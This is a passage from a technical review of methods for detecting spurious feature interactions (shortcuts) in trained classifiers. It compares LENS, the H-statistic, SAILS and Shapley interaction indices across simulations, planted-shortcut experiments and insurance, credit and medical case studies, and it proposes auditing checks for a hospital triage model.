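The method did much worse in Gao and Sun's comparison. They generated 20,000 cases from fifty normally distributed features, with three true pairs in the "sparse" design. The following table also includes a design without interactions and one with correlated copies of the features in one true pair. It also shows results for DIAMOND, a method that compares each pair with artificial copies of the features. The false discovery proportion is the share of reported pairs that are not in the formula.

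| Method | Additive data: runs with any false pair | Sparse design: pairs reported | Sparse design: false discovery proportion | Correlated copies: false discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 10% | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 90% | 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| H², normal approximation | 100% | 74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
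| iLOCO, data split | 45% | 399 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| iLOCO, small models | 100% | 488 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These results are consistent with the coverage tests. The data-split interval estimates a difference in error among four particular trained models. Those models differ slightly by chance, so that difference in error is rarely exactly zero, even for two irrelevant features. With enough test cases, an accurate interval will exclude zero. An auditor would need to check whether the interaction is large enough to matter, which is the purpose of the floor in LENS.

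All of these selection methods require retraining, so an outside auditor can't use them. The auditor could still rank pairs by energy and apply the same floor to a single model. Gao and Sun tried this with boosted trees and got lists short enough to check by hand, with about six pairs instead of three in the sparse design and about three false pairs in every run on additive data.

It is also debatable whether an auditor should discard the extra pairs. Another training sample would probably not reproduce them, but they are part of the model the hospital uses. If the deployed triage classifier learned from noise to treat a combination of attributes as urgent, it will do the same with real patients. A developer can use replication to judge whether the next version is likely to have the same interaction, but an auditor is concerned first with the current version.

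### What counts as a false positive

The last column of the table raises a similar problem. In that design, the formula contains the interaction x₀x₁. The features x₂ and x₃ are noisy copies of x₀ and x₁, with a correlation of 0.9, but are not part of the interaction. The pairs (x₀, x₃), (x₂, x₁) and (x₂, x₃) are therefore proxies for the true pair, and Gao and Sun count them as false.

With boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two proxies in 19 of 20 runs, and two false pairs out of three give the false discovery proportion of 0.67. With the neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs, which covered three different numbers of features. DIAMOND has a lower false discovery proportion than LENS with trees, but only because it often reported nothing useful. With boosted trees, it found the true pair in 55% of runs.

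The proxy interactions arise because a tree can split on either x₁ or x₃ when the two are nearly equal, so some of the effect of x₀x₁ ends up in x₀x₃. The distortion that Herbinger and colleagues found is not the cause, since LENS averages over a grid with product weights. The second model reproduced the proxy interactions at about a seventh of the strength of the true one. Gao and Sun conclude that these are correct detections for a test of the model's interactions.

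Whether a proxy is a false positive therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. A scientist trying to recover the formula would be misled. For an auditor, the proxy describes how the model behaves. Take the earlier record that lists the hospital twice, as B and as a billing code B′, and suppose the classifier now computes

3.5AB + 0.5AB′.

While the two codes agree, the model gives the same output as 4AB. If the hospital changes its billing provider, so that B′ becomes 0, the model gives the hospital's portable scans log-odds of 3.5 instead of 4. The model therefore uses an interaction between A and B′, even though the data were generated without one. From this pair, the developer can also learn that deleting the hospital code won't remove the shortcut, because a retrained model could use the billing code instead.

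The network has proxies too, but most were too weak to pass a floor of 2% of the spread of predictions. When Gao and Sun lowered the floor to 1%, the network's false discovery proportion rose from 0.03 to 0.36. Raising the floor to 10% removed nearly all the proxies from the trees, but it also removed 84% of the true interactions in the ten benchmark formulas that they considered large enough to matter. A threshold on strength can't separate a proxy from an equally weak true interaction.

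### The same argument for a random forest

Inglis and colleagues found a different kind of false interaction between correlated features. They repeated their random-forest experiment after replacing x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄, which has a correlation of about 0.92 with x₄. The formula still adds the effects of the two features, but the forest now showed a moderate interaction between them. This interaction remained when they dropped the denominator of H. They attribute it to biased partial dependence curves and note that a forest can't predict values outside the range of its training outcomes, which pulls its extreme predictions towards the middle.

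This interaction is not in the data, but the forest may still have learned it. As with 2A + 2B, correlation alone can't produce interaction energy in an additive model, so a positive energy means that the forest is not additive in x₄ and x₅. Although the curves are biased estimates of the formula, they are correct averages of the forest's predictions.

A likely cause is the one in the small tree above. Once a tree has split on x₄, the cases in each branch have similar values of x₅, so x₅ has less left to explain. The tree may then split on x₅ in one branch but not in another. The forest's interaction is like a proxy in this respect, and an auditor who changes x₄ and x₅ separately would see its effect.

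A proxy, however, carries part of an interaction that exists in the data, whereas the forest's interaction has no such source. The practical effect of the forest's interaction is also less certain, because much of the energy may come from combinations that hardly occur. Inglis and colleagues recommend checking a suspected interaction in a plot of the joint partial dependence. The plot could show that the interaction lies in a corner with few cases, but it uses the same predictions as H, so it can't show whether the formula contains the interaction. Training an additive model to imitate the forest, as Enouen and Liu suggest, would better test how much the interaction matters for real records.

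### Different models of the same data

A June 2026 simulation by Heiß and colleagues shows how much the learned interactions can vary. Their method, SAILS, checks whether the effect of small changes in one feature depends on the values of the others.

The simulation used 1,000 cases and nine features, with x₁ interacting with five of the others. The other three had no effect, but one of them, x₇, had a correlation of about 0.85 with x₁. Over 30 repetitions, SAILS was first applied to the formula itself. It detected the five true interactions and correctly found none for x₇. So a strong correlation between two features need not lead to a false positive when the model is additive in them and the method uses only realistic combinations of their values.

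The results were less clear for fitted models. They were mostly correct for boosted trees that were allowed only the true interactions, and varied more for unrestricted trees. For a support vector machine, which predicts from a case's similarity to training cases, SAILS often reported interactions with every feature. Heiß and colleagues say they can't easily check this result because nobody knows which interactions the fitted models learned.

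The reports may well be correct. A support vector machine of this type compares whole records, so it can mix all the features slightly. Predictions from a fitted model also contain no random noise, so a significance test can easily detect tiny effects. Unlike LENS, SAILS has no minimum strength. In the correlated setting, the four types of fitted model explained between 81% and 82% of the variation in new data, so a developer could not have used accuracy to tell which interactions each had learned.

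### What these simulations leave untested for shortcuts

All of these studies define a true interaction as one that appears in the formula for the outcome. If the triage classifier's training data were simulated this way, the formula would have to include the portable-scan pair, and a measure that detected the pair would be counted as successful. None of the studies changes the formula after training, so they can't show whether a measure separates a shortcut from a lasting relationship.

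The features are also unlike the attributes in a typical record. Gao and Sun use twelve grid points for each numerical feature, so after they remove row and column effects, the table for a pair of features has 11 × 11 = 121 numbers that can vary freely. Two models that fit unrelated noise are therefore unlikely to produce similar tables. If the noise has no preferred pattern, two equally strong tables typically overlap by only about 9%.

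The interaction between two yes/no attributes has only one free number, the value of the four-term difference. In two unrelated models, this difference will have the same sign half the time, and θ is just the ratio of its sizes. Replication is therefore much weaker evidence for pairs like the one in the triage example, and the error rates from these simulations may not apply to them.

The simulations also leave rare combinations untested. In the sparse design, the products of normally distributed features affect nearly every case. Suppose instead that A and B each occur in 1% of 20,000 records and that half of these occurrences coincide, so 100 patients have both. With product weights, the strength of 4AB is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 0.04. If the classifier's predictions have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the 2% floor is 0.04. LENS would therefore discard the pair, even though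 it changes the log-odds of each of the 100 patients by 4.

In most of these experiments, the model predicts a number, and Heiß and colleagues have not yet extended SAILS to classification. Little and colleagues did simulate yes/no outcomes, but still with normally distributed features. The simulations therefore provide little evidence on whether an auditor should measure interactions in log-odds or in probabilities.

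## Experiments that plant a shortcut and test whether explanations find it

In the simulations described so far, the interactions were part of the formula for the outcome, so a model that learned them had learned something true. Other researchers add a shortcut to real data. They know it has no real bearing on the label because they put it there, and they can test whether an explanation of the trained model reveals it.

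The design has four steps.

1. Choose an artefact, such as a hospital tag, and add it to the training cases of one class.
2. Train one model on the altered data and a clean model on the original data.
3. Add the artefact to new cases, and confirm that this changes the planted model's predictions but not the clean model's.
4. Explain the predictions of both models and compare the explanations.

The check in step 3 is necessary because models don't always learn what a researcher plants. In synthetic tests by Oh, random forests learned small interactions even when the true rule was additive, as in the simulations above, and models given two near-duplicate features relied mainly on one of them.

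### Shortcuts the user suspects and shortcuts the user doesn't

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied this design to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one target class. To test whether a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the target class. They classed a network as relying on the artefact if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every artefact.

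The experiments tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Influence rankings list the training images that most affected a prediction.

They compared heatmaps using a similarity index that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical images. They read values above 0.75 as high similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag.

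| Heatmaps compared | Three common methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted model on tagged images, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, against the same ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Planted model against clean model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

A user who suspects the tag can check heatmaps of tagged images. The planted model's heatmaps highlight the tag, but the clean model's highlight it almost as clearly, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. A user who doesn't suspect the tag may see only untagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of those images don't reveal the shortcut. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a user looking for it.

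Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. When the user tested for the shortcuts, the scores detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the user tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between models with a planted shortcut and clean models.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. People who saw only predictions gave the model with the planted shortcut a median of 4, with or without the warning. Without the warning, each kind of explanation lowered that median only to 3, the middle of the scale. Influence rankings also lowered the clean model's median to 3, so some of the drop may reflect general caution. Only people who had both the warning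 and concept scores rejected the model with the shortcut, giving it a median of 2.

### Information that people don't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artefacts, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. On untagged images, a similarity of 0.35 is also hard to interpret, because it shows that two heatmaps differ, but heatmaps from two clean models might differ just as much.

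They asked instead whether a computer could tell planted models from clean ones by their explanations. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 planted and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. On one set of images, the detector classified at least 98% of heatmaps correctly, even for images that had no artefact and belonged to classes unconnected with it. A person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. On a simpler set of images, overall accuracy with heatmaps was between 72% and 83%.

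This fits the study with human users, because the detector had learned from 70 models with the same artefact, whereas an auditor usually has one model and no examples of its shortcut. The result still shows that people can miss a shortcut even when the explanation contains enough information to find it.

Interaction scores would remove part of the difficulty for tables of attributes, because a ranking of all 435 pairs includes the portable machine and the particular hospital whether or not anyone suspects them. But the auditor's sample still has to contain both attributes. If every record came from other hospitals, B would always be 0 and the pair's interaction energy and marginal Shapley index would both be zero, leaving the auditor in the same position as someone looking at heatmaps of untagged images.

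### The closest tests of a planted pair

A limited search found no experiment that plants an AND pair, an exclusive-or pair or several shortcuts at once in training data and then tests whether interaction indices find them. The results for single artefacts therefore apply to pairs only by analogy. Delaunay tried to recover two-word rules with Shapley interaction indices, but those rules were in the instructions given to language models, not in their training data.

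In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted pairs of made-up words, absent from the original texts, in training data from film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They used two types of neural network. In one shortcut, either of two indicator words determined the label, but only if a certain context word also appeared. In another, the order of the two indicator words determined the label.

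Bastings and colleagues also inserted single shortcut words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. Training therefore included incomplete pairs, which makes later queries about such pairs less artificial. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, the planted networks were at least 99.7% accurate and the clean ones performed at chance. On ordinary texts, the planted networks' average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a normal test would not have exposed the shortcuts.

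For each prediction, the researchers ranked the words by importance and checked whether the two shortcut words came first. Some popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, and results could change considerably depending on settings such as whether a method used probabilities or log-odds.

A perfect result on this test would not show that the words affect the prediction only when they appear together. An additive rule can give both words the same Shapley values as an AND rule, as with the portable machine and the hospital, and only the interaction index distinguishes the two rules.

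The ordered pair would be harder to describe. Suppose one order adds 4 to the log-odds, the other subtracts 4, and deleting either word removes the effect. The index is then +4 for one order and −4 for the other. If both orders are equally common, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 4. An auditor would learn from these averages that the two words interact, but not that their order matters, because order is not one of the players.

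The nearest example for exclusive-or is a small demonstration in *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020), which uses a neural network that gives a large output when exactly one of two features is on. A standard method for scoring single features, with both features off as its baseline, gave the features the same scores when both were on as when both were off. The paper's pairwise method distinguished the two cases by finding a negative interaction when both features were on.

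Shapley scores behave the same way. If the log-odds are 4 when exactly one attribute is present and 0 otherwise, and unknown attributes count as absent, both Shapley values are 0 for a patient with both attributes and for a patient with neither. The interaction index is −8 for the patient with both and 0 for the patient with neither, but this difference depends on the baseline. With the marginal value function and independent attributes that each occur in half the records, the index is −2 for both patients. The demonstration also had only two features, so it can't show whether the pair would stand out among hundreds.

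### Recent tests look at one attribute at a time

In 2025, Le and colleagues varied the strength of a planted shortcut. They trained a network to tell land birds from water birds in images that combined each bird with a land or water background. The network correctly classified 98% of land birds on water when half of the land birds in the training data were on water, 78% when 5% were, and 34% when none were. Testing only one level of correlation between bird and background could therefore mislead readers about how much models rely on a shortcut.

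They also used heatmaps to find neurons that focus on the colour patch in the skin photographs described earlier. Disconnecting the neurons that focused on it most only raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%. Other neurons responded to both the patch and the lesion, so removing them would also remove useful information. The method needs an outline of each patch, so it applies only to shortcuts the user already knows about.

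Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, rank the fields in network traffic data by how much information each gives about the label, then examine the top fields by hand. They did not plant a shortcut, but their method relies on the claim that any field a model uses as a shortcut must carry some information about the label on its own. The claim fails for an exclusive-or rule like the one for stars and moons, because neither attribute in the pair helps predict the label alone.

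If urgency in the training data followed the probabilities that 4AB gives, each attribute in the AND pair would provide about 0.05 bits of information about urgency on its own, and the two together would provide about 0.18 bits. A ranking of single attributes could easily place both below stronger ones. Ranking pairs by their joint information would avoid this, but it requires the training labels.

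### When the attributes are not inputs

In the triage example, A and B are fields in a record, so an auditor can change either one directly. In an image or a text, the attribute may be a metal token, a blurred background or a phrase. Computing a pairwise effect requires four versions of each case: with both attributes, with only the first, with only the second and with neither. A researcher who plants the artefacts can easily make these versions from clean originals, but an auditor who finds artefacts already in an image has to remove them.

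Removing part of an input can itself change a classifier's prediction. In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) masked parts of photographs that a standard image network had classified correctly, and the network then labelled a panda as a soccer ball and a corgi as a doormat. They attribute such errors to missingness bias, which occurs when a network treats the mask as part of the picture.

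The effect of such bias on an interaction score depends on how the errors combine. Suppose each removal leaves a blemish that shifts the log-odds by e. If two blemishes shift them by 2e, the errors cancel:

f(1,1) − [f(1,0) + e] − [f(0,1) + e] + [f(0,0) + 2e] = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

But if the network reacts the same way to two blemishes as to one, the last shift is e instead of 2e, and the result is wrong by −e. For example, if a blemish lowers the log-odds by 1.5, a network with no interaction would appear to have an interaction of 1.5. Applying the same edits to a clean model would expose the error, but an outside auditor rarely has such a model.

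Kang and colleagues avoid masks by using vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small squares and can process it with some squares left out. They remove one of 196 squares at a time and record how the prediction changes. Extending this to pairs would take another 19,110 predictions per image. Leaving out squares also requires control over how the network processes the image, so an auditor who can only submit pictures couldn't do it. An attribute like a blurred background is spread across many squares, so no single square corresponds to it.

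Editing text has similar problems. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) replace suspect words with close alternatives and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of a shortcut. In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive. The network may have relied on "bread", but the edit also produced the odd phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", which could have affected the prediction too.

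### How Archipelago's developers tested it

*How does this interaction affect me?* presents Archipelago, whose detector, described earlier, squares joint effects in two settings of the other features. The paper's experiments cover numerical functions, text and images, but none includes a planted shortcut. Archipelago blacks out image regions and replaces absent words with underscores, and both could introduce missingness bias.

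The numerical tests used functions of 40 features with known interactions. *How does this interaction affect me?* reports the chance that an interacting pair outranks one that doesn't interact, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Products of two features | Three functions with 20-feature ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.55–0.78 |
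| Archipelago's detector | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The results for the Shapley interaction index probably reflect estimation error. In a 20-way AND whose output rises by 2, the exact index separates the pairs perfectly, with 2/19 for each pair inside the AND and 0 for every unrelated pair. But the joint effect of a pair appears only when the other 18 features are all present, and a sampling method can easily miss those cases. Archipelago's detector always checks the setting in which every feature has its actual value. The researchers chose functions whose interactions appear in the detector's two settings, so the test favours their method. The first column is more relevant to a shortcut that needs only two attributes, and all three methods were perfect there.

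The researchers compared explanations of real models with human judgements. For film reviews, they measured how well each method's scores for phrases correlated with people's ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. For images, they tested whether highly scored regions belonged to the object that the network had predicted. Archipelago scored 0.92 and the Shapley interaction index 0.53, with 0.5 again equal to guessing.

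These comparisons don't measure how well either method would find shortcuts. Archipelago scores the whole effect of a phrase, whereas the Shapley interaction index scores only how far the words' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, so there is little reason to expect the index to match a sentiment rating. Agreement with people can even be a sign that an explanation is wrong. If a network recognises a dog by a tag in the corner of the photograph, a correct explanation would highlight the tag and score lower for agreement with people.

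### An experiment that would settle the matter

An experiment on planted pairs could use existing methods. Suppose a developer has hospital records with 28 attributes, in which 62% of cases are urgent, and adds two meaningless yes/no attributes, A and B. To plant an AND shortcut without changing any labels, the developer gives both attributes to 40% of the urgent cases and 1.2% of the others, then splits the rest of each group equally among the other three combinations. Each attribute then occurs in half of the records, A and B are uncorrelated, and having both adds about 4 to the log-odds of urgency.

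The developer could change the shares to plant the additive rule 2A + 2B or an exclusive-or rule, and to raise the correlation between A and B to 1/3 or 0.8. The clean control would contain the same two attributes at the same correlation, assigned without regard to urgency. Following Cardozo and colleagues, the developer could train 100 models for each combination of rule and correlation. Adding 200 clean models at each correlation would bring the total to 1,500.

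The developer would next check what each model had learned by setting A and B to all four combinations in held-out records. For an AND shortcut, adding both attributes to a record should often switch the prediction to "urgent", and adding only one should rarely do so. At a correlation of 0.8, some models would probably learn something closer to 2A + 2B, because only a tenth of the records have exactly one attribute. The developer should therefore compare each measure with both the planted rule and what the model learned.

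Each measure would need its own threshold because the scales differ. The developer could use half of the clean models to set each threshold at the score that the pair A and B exceeds only 5% of the time. The developer could then measure the false alarm rate on the other half and the detection rate on the models with the planted shortcut. The rank of A and B among all 435 pairs would indicate how far down the list an auditor would have to look.

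If the models learn the planted rules exactly and the estimates have no error, the formulas predict the following values for the mean absolute Shapley interaction index.

| Planted rule | Marginal, independent | Marginal, correlation 0.8 | Conditional, independent | Conditional, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4AB | 1 | 1.64 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 2A + 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 3.28 | 2 | 0.72 |
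| Clean control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the conditional index gives the additive shortcut twice the score of the exclusive-or shortcut. This would help an auditor find a spurious pair but mislead one who wants to know whether the model uses the attributes jointly. The experiment should therefore record separately whether an explanation finds the pair and whether it correctly identifies joint use.

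The H-statistic may do badly for a different reason. In a clean model, the joint partial dependence on A and B should be nearly flat, which is where H² is least reliable. If many clean models have a high H², the threshold will be close to 1, and the AND shortcut will fall below it, since its H² is 0.33 when the attributes are independent. Interaction energy should not have this problem.

In a version with images, a tag and a stripe could be planted as the shortcut. The developer would compute their interaction once by adding them to clean originals and again by masking them, as an auditor would have to. The difference between the two scores would measure the error from editing. People could then review the ranked pairs and say whether they would recommend the model. Only some reviewers would be warned about possible shortcuts, to show whether a high interaction score helps people who don't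 already suspect the pair.

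## Pairs found in real models, and how to tell whether they are spurious

With real data, nobody knows in advance which combinations are shortcuts, so an auditor who finds a strong interaction has to work out where it came from. Car insurance provides a well-documented example.

### New cars of one brand

Gao and Sun applied LENS, their two-model method, to 678,013 French motor policies. They trained boosted trees to predict claims from nine attributes, which form 36 pairs. They measured interactions in the logarithm of the claim rate, because effects in the insurance tariff are additive on that scale, and repeated the analysis on five random splits of the policies.

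The age and brand of the car were the strongest pair every time. In the first division, new cars of brand B12 accounted for 64% of the pair's interaction energy. Their predicted claim rate was 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand would give. Their claim rate was also high in the raw records, at 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

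This resembles the AND pattern of 4AB. Suppose a model adds c to the output only when two attributes, with shares p and r, are both present. With product weights, the residual for cases with both is c(1 − p)(1 − r), and those cases hold a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the energy. New B12 cars had a residual of 0.85 and a 0.64 share of the energy, so c is 0.85/0.64, or 1.33. If nothing else about age and brand interacted, the model would be multiplying the claim rate of these cars by about 3.8. The pair's root energy was 0.151, so these cars have only about 2% of the weight in the grid (0.64 × 0.151²/0.85²). An uncommon combination can therefore top a ranking by energy if its effect is large enough.

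The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern in this division, and 90% on average over all five. Vehicle age and region was the fourth strongest pair on average, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern in the first division and never more than 21%. Both models had learned a separate correction for new cars in each region, and the corrections disagreed in most regions. Each model had seen only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region, so the corrections were probably noise. An auditor looking at energy alone could not have told this pair from the real ones.

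Even with this much data, some pairs passed or failed depending on how the policies were divided. The pair of region and bonus-malus (the French scale that sets premiums by a driver's claims history) passed in one of five divisions. With only 20,000 policies per model, the second model barely reproduced several of the seven strongest pairs.

Eleven pairs passed in at least four divisions. They include all five interactions that the actuaries Schelldorfer and Wüthrich had reported, and all five that had a nonzero H in a boosted model in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (Havrylenko and Heger, 2022). But Havrylenko and Heger analysed the same 678,013 policies and compared their results with earlier work on them. This agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because any peculiarity of the portfolio would affect every study that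 uses it.

### Why a pattern can replicate and still be an accident

Gao and Sun do not explain the high claim rate of new B12 cars in their main text. The brand is hard to investigate because the public data do not include its name. The copy on OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets, describes the brands only as "unknown categories".

Several explanations would fit the numbers. The cars might belong to a rental company, with many drivers who don't know the car. The insurer might have recorded too short a period of cover for one batch of policies, which would inflate the claims per policy-year. New cars of this brand might also have some feature that causes accidents. A second model would reproduce the pattern in all three cases, because both halves of the data come from the same portfolio. Gao and Sun prove that comparing two independently trained models cancels their random errors on average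 but leaves any error that both models share.

If the rental explanation were right, the combination would be much like the portable scans in the triage example. It would predict claims very well as long as the rental company bought B12 cars. If the company switched to another brand, private buyers of new B12 cars would pay too much for insurance, and the rental company would pay too little.

### Credit and cancer models

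The French model predicted claims better than an additive model did, so its interactions were at least useful. On two credit datasets with 253 pairs each, Gao and Sun found that boosted trees were slightly less accurate than an additive model. LENS kept an average of two pairs on the dataset of 10,459 credit applications and five on the dataset of 30,000 card holders. Without its minimum-strength requirement, it kept 23 and 35, and adding those pairs to the additive model made the predictions worse.

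The short lists were also unstable. For the credit applications, the lists from two divisions shared on average only 5% of their combined pairs. For the card holders, only one pair appeared every time: the latest repayment status and a bill amount.

A developer in this position can use the additive model, which predicts at least as well. On the log-odds scale, it can't contain a combination whose attributes matter only jointly, though it could still contain a shortcut like 2A + 2B. But for an auditor of the boosted trees, a pair that comes from noise still matters because it affects the applicants the model scores.

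A pair can also score high but show no interaction when plotted. Inglis and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict cervical biopsy results, using medical records from a dataset of 858 patients. They ranked pairs by root energy in log-odds and kept the eight with values above 0.08, a cutoff they chose after looking at the distribution. One of the eight combined a patient's number of sexually transmitted diseases with her number of sexual partners, but its joint partial dependence surface was flat, with no sign of an interaction. Another pair, age and a history of genital warts, also scored fairly high, but its two curves were parallel.

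This version of H leaves out the denominator, so the denominator can't be the cause. One possible cause is the sample, because Inglis and colleagues computed the scores from 30 randomly chosen patients. Another is that the interaction exists but is too small to see. A change of 0.08 in log-odds, which moves a probability of 10% to 10.7%, would hardly show on a colour scale that covers several units. In either case, an auditor who took the pair from the ranking without plotting it would be investigating an interaction that is negligible or absent.

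Earlier research had found that having several children raises the risk of cervical cancer, particularly after infection with the virus HPV, but the model in the same study showed no interaction between the number of pregnancies and an HPV diagnosis. Inglis and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few cancer cases. A missing interaction can also reveal a weakness in the model, but only to someone who knows which interactions to expect.

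### Language, speech and image models

Researchers have also applied interaction indices to models whose inputs are words, sounds or pixels. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) tested whether interactions follow the known structure of the data. For two words in a sentence, they ran the model on the full sentence, without the first word, without the second and without both. They took the usual four-term difference and divided its size by the size of the full output. This method takes less computation than a full Shapley calculation because it leaves all the other words in place.

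In two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, words close together interacted more than distant ones. Words in an expression such as "break a leg" often interacted more than other pairs at the same distance, as one would expect if the meaning belongs to the whole phrase. In a speech model, neighbouring sounds interacted more where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met, which fits the phonetic finding that vowels depend more on their surroundings.

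Singhvi and colleagues thus checked the scores against outside information, including grammatical analysis and phonetics. They were not looking for shortcuts, but their results suggest why searching for one would be difficult. A passage of 50 words has 1,225 pairs, and neighbouring words and idioms would rank highest for legitimate reasons. An auditor could compare each pair with others at the same distance, as they did, to make unusual pairs stand out more. Their score also measures only the size of an interaction, so an auditor could not tell from it which answer the two words favour.

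According to Oh, Butler and colleagues scaled up interaction searches to large language models in 2025. A suspicious pair of phrases found this way would still need the same follow-up as a pair of fields in a hospital record.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest check is to take a patient with both attributes, change one of them and query the model again. Under 4AB, removing either attribute lowers the log-odds from 4 to 0, so the probability of "urgent" falls from 0.98 to 0.50. Under 2A + 2B, removing one lowers the log-odds only to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The following table includes four other rules that give this patient the same prediction.

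| Classifier | Both present | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4AB | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2A + 2B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 if either is present | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 if A and B are equal | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The fourth query matters because single changes can't distinguish 4AB from the rule in the fifth row, which has the same form as the rule for stars and moons. In the last row, the proxy C is the field that identifies the particular hospital's portable machine. If the auditor changes A and B but not C, the prediction doesn't change, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the combination.

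A real classifier also uses the image and the other attributes, so the drop varies from patient to patient. The auditor should repeat the queries for every record with both attributes and look at the whole range of results. If the drop is large for some patients and absent for others, a third attribute may be involved, as in the day-and-night example.

Oh made a similar check on a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. Smoking and body-mass index (BMI) were by far the strongest pair, with an average interaction of $3,464, compared with $899 for the next pair. For smokers with a BMI of 30 or more, a patient's other attributes added an average of $7,198 to the effect of smoking. For smokers with a lower BMI, they reduced it by an average of $8,804. When Oh then switched only the smoking status of 50 people, the changes in their predicted charges had a correlation of 0.963 with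 the scores for smoking.

Both sets of numbers came from querying the same model, so their agreement shows that the scores describe the model well. It does not show that smoking and obesity together raise medical costs, and Oh makes no causal claim. A doctor would find this pair plausible and the portable-scan pair suspicious, yet both pairs would pass this check.

### Error rates in the four groups

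To find out whether the combination leads to mistakes, the auditor needs records with known outcomes, and would naturally compare patients with both attributes, only A, only B and neither. At q = 0.45, where the correlation is 0.8, a sample of 1,000 records has about 450 patients with both attributes and 450 with neither, but only about 50 with only A and 50 with only B.

Fifty patients give a rough estimate. If the true error rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with just under 4 points for a group of 450. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 patients in each mismatched group, or 5,000 records in all. An auditor can avoid collecting most of those records by choosing extra ones from the mismatched groups.

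The four groups can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose urgency in the sample follows the probabilities that 4AB gives. Then 98% of the patients with both attributes are urgent, and a classifier that marks all of them urgent is wrong for only 2%, so this looks like its best group. The shortcut fails for the patients who have both attributes but are not urgent. A sample of 1,000 records would contain only about eight of them, and the classifier would give each one a 0.98 probability of being urgent.

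Researchers who study shortcuts therefore usually divide cases by label as well. Halder and colleagues use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. In a standard set of bird photographs, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, and the difficult groups are water birds on land and land birds on water. For the triage classifier, dividing by label as well would give eight groups instead of four.

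The pattern of false alarms also helps to distinguish the rules. Among non-urgent patients, 4AB would cause false alarms mainly when both attributes are present, while 2A + 2B would also commonly cause them when only one is. A high error rate in a group doesn't prove that the attributes caused the errors, because its patients may be harder to classify. A developer could retrain the model without A and B and see whether the errors among the same patients fall. If they don't, either the attributes didn't cause them or the new model relies on a proxy such as C.

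Such a comparison within the portfolio would probably show no problem for new B12 cars, because the model predicts a high claim rate and the raw records contain one. An insurer needs to know whether the rate would stay high under different conditions.

### Data from another site or a later period

Testing the triage classifier at another hospital would reveal only half of the problem. Attribute B means that the scan came from one particular hospital, so B is 0 everywhere else and the combination never occurs there. The test could reveal urgent patients whom the classifier misses when the shortcut is unavailable, but not false alarms among patients with both attributes.

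A more direct test uses scans taken after the same hospital has bought more portable machines. Suppose only half of the patients with portable scans are now urgent, but the classifier 4AB still gives each of them a probability of 0.98. In a group of 20, its predictions imply 19 or 20 urgent patients, but only about 10 would be urgent, so even a group this small would reveal the failure.

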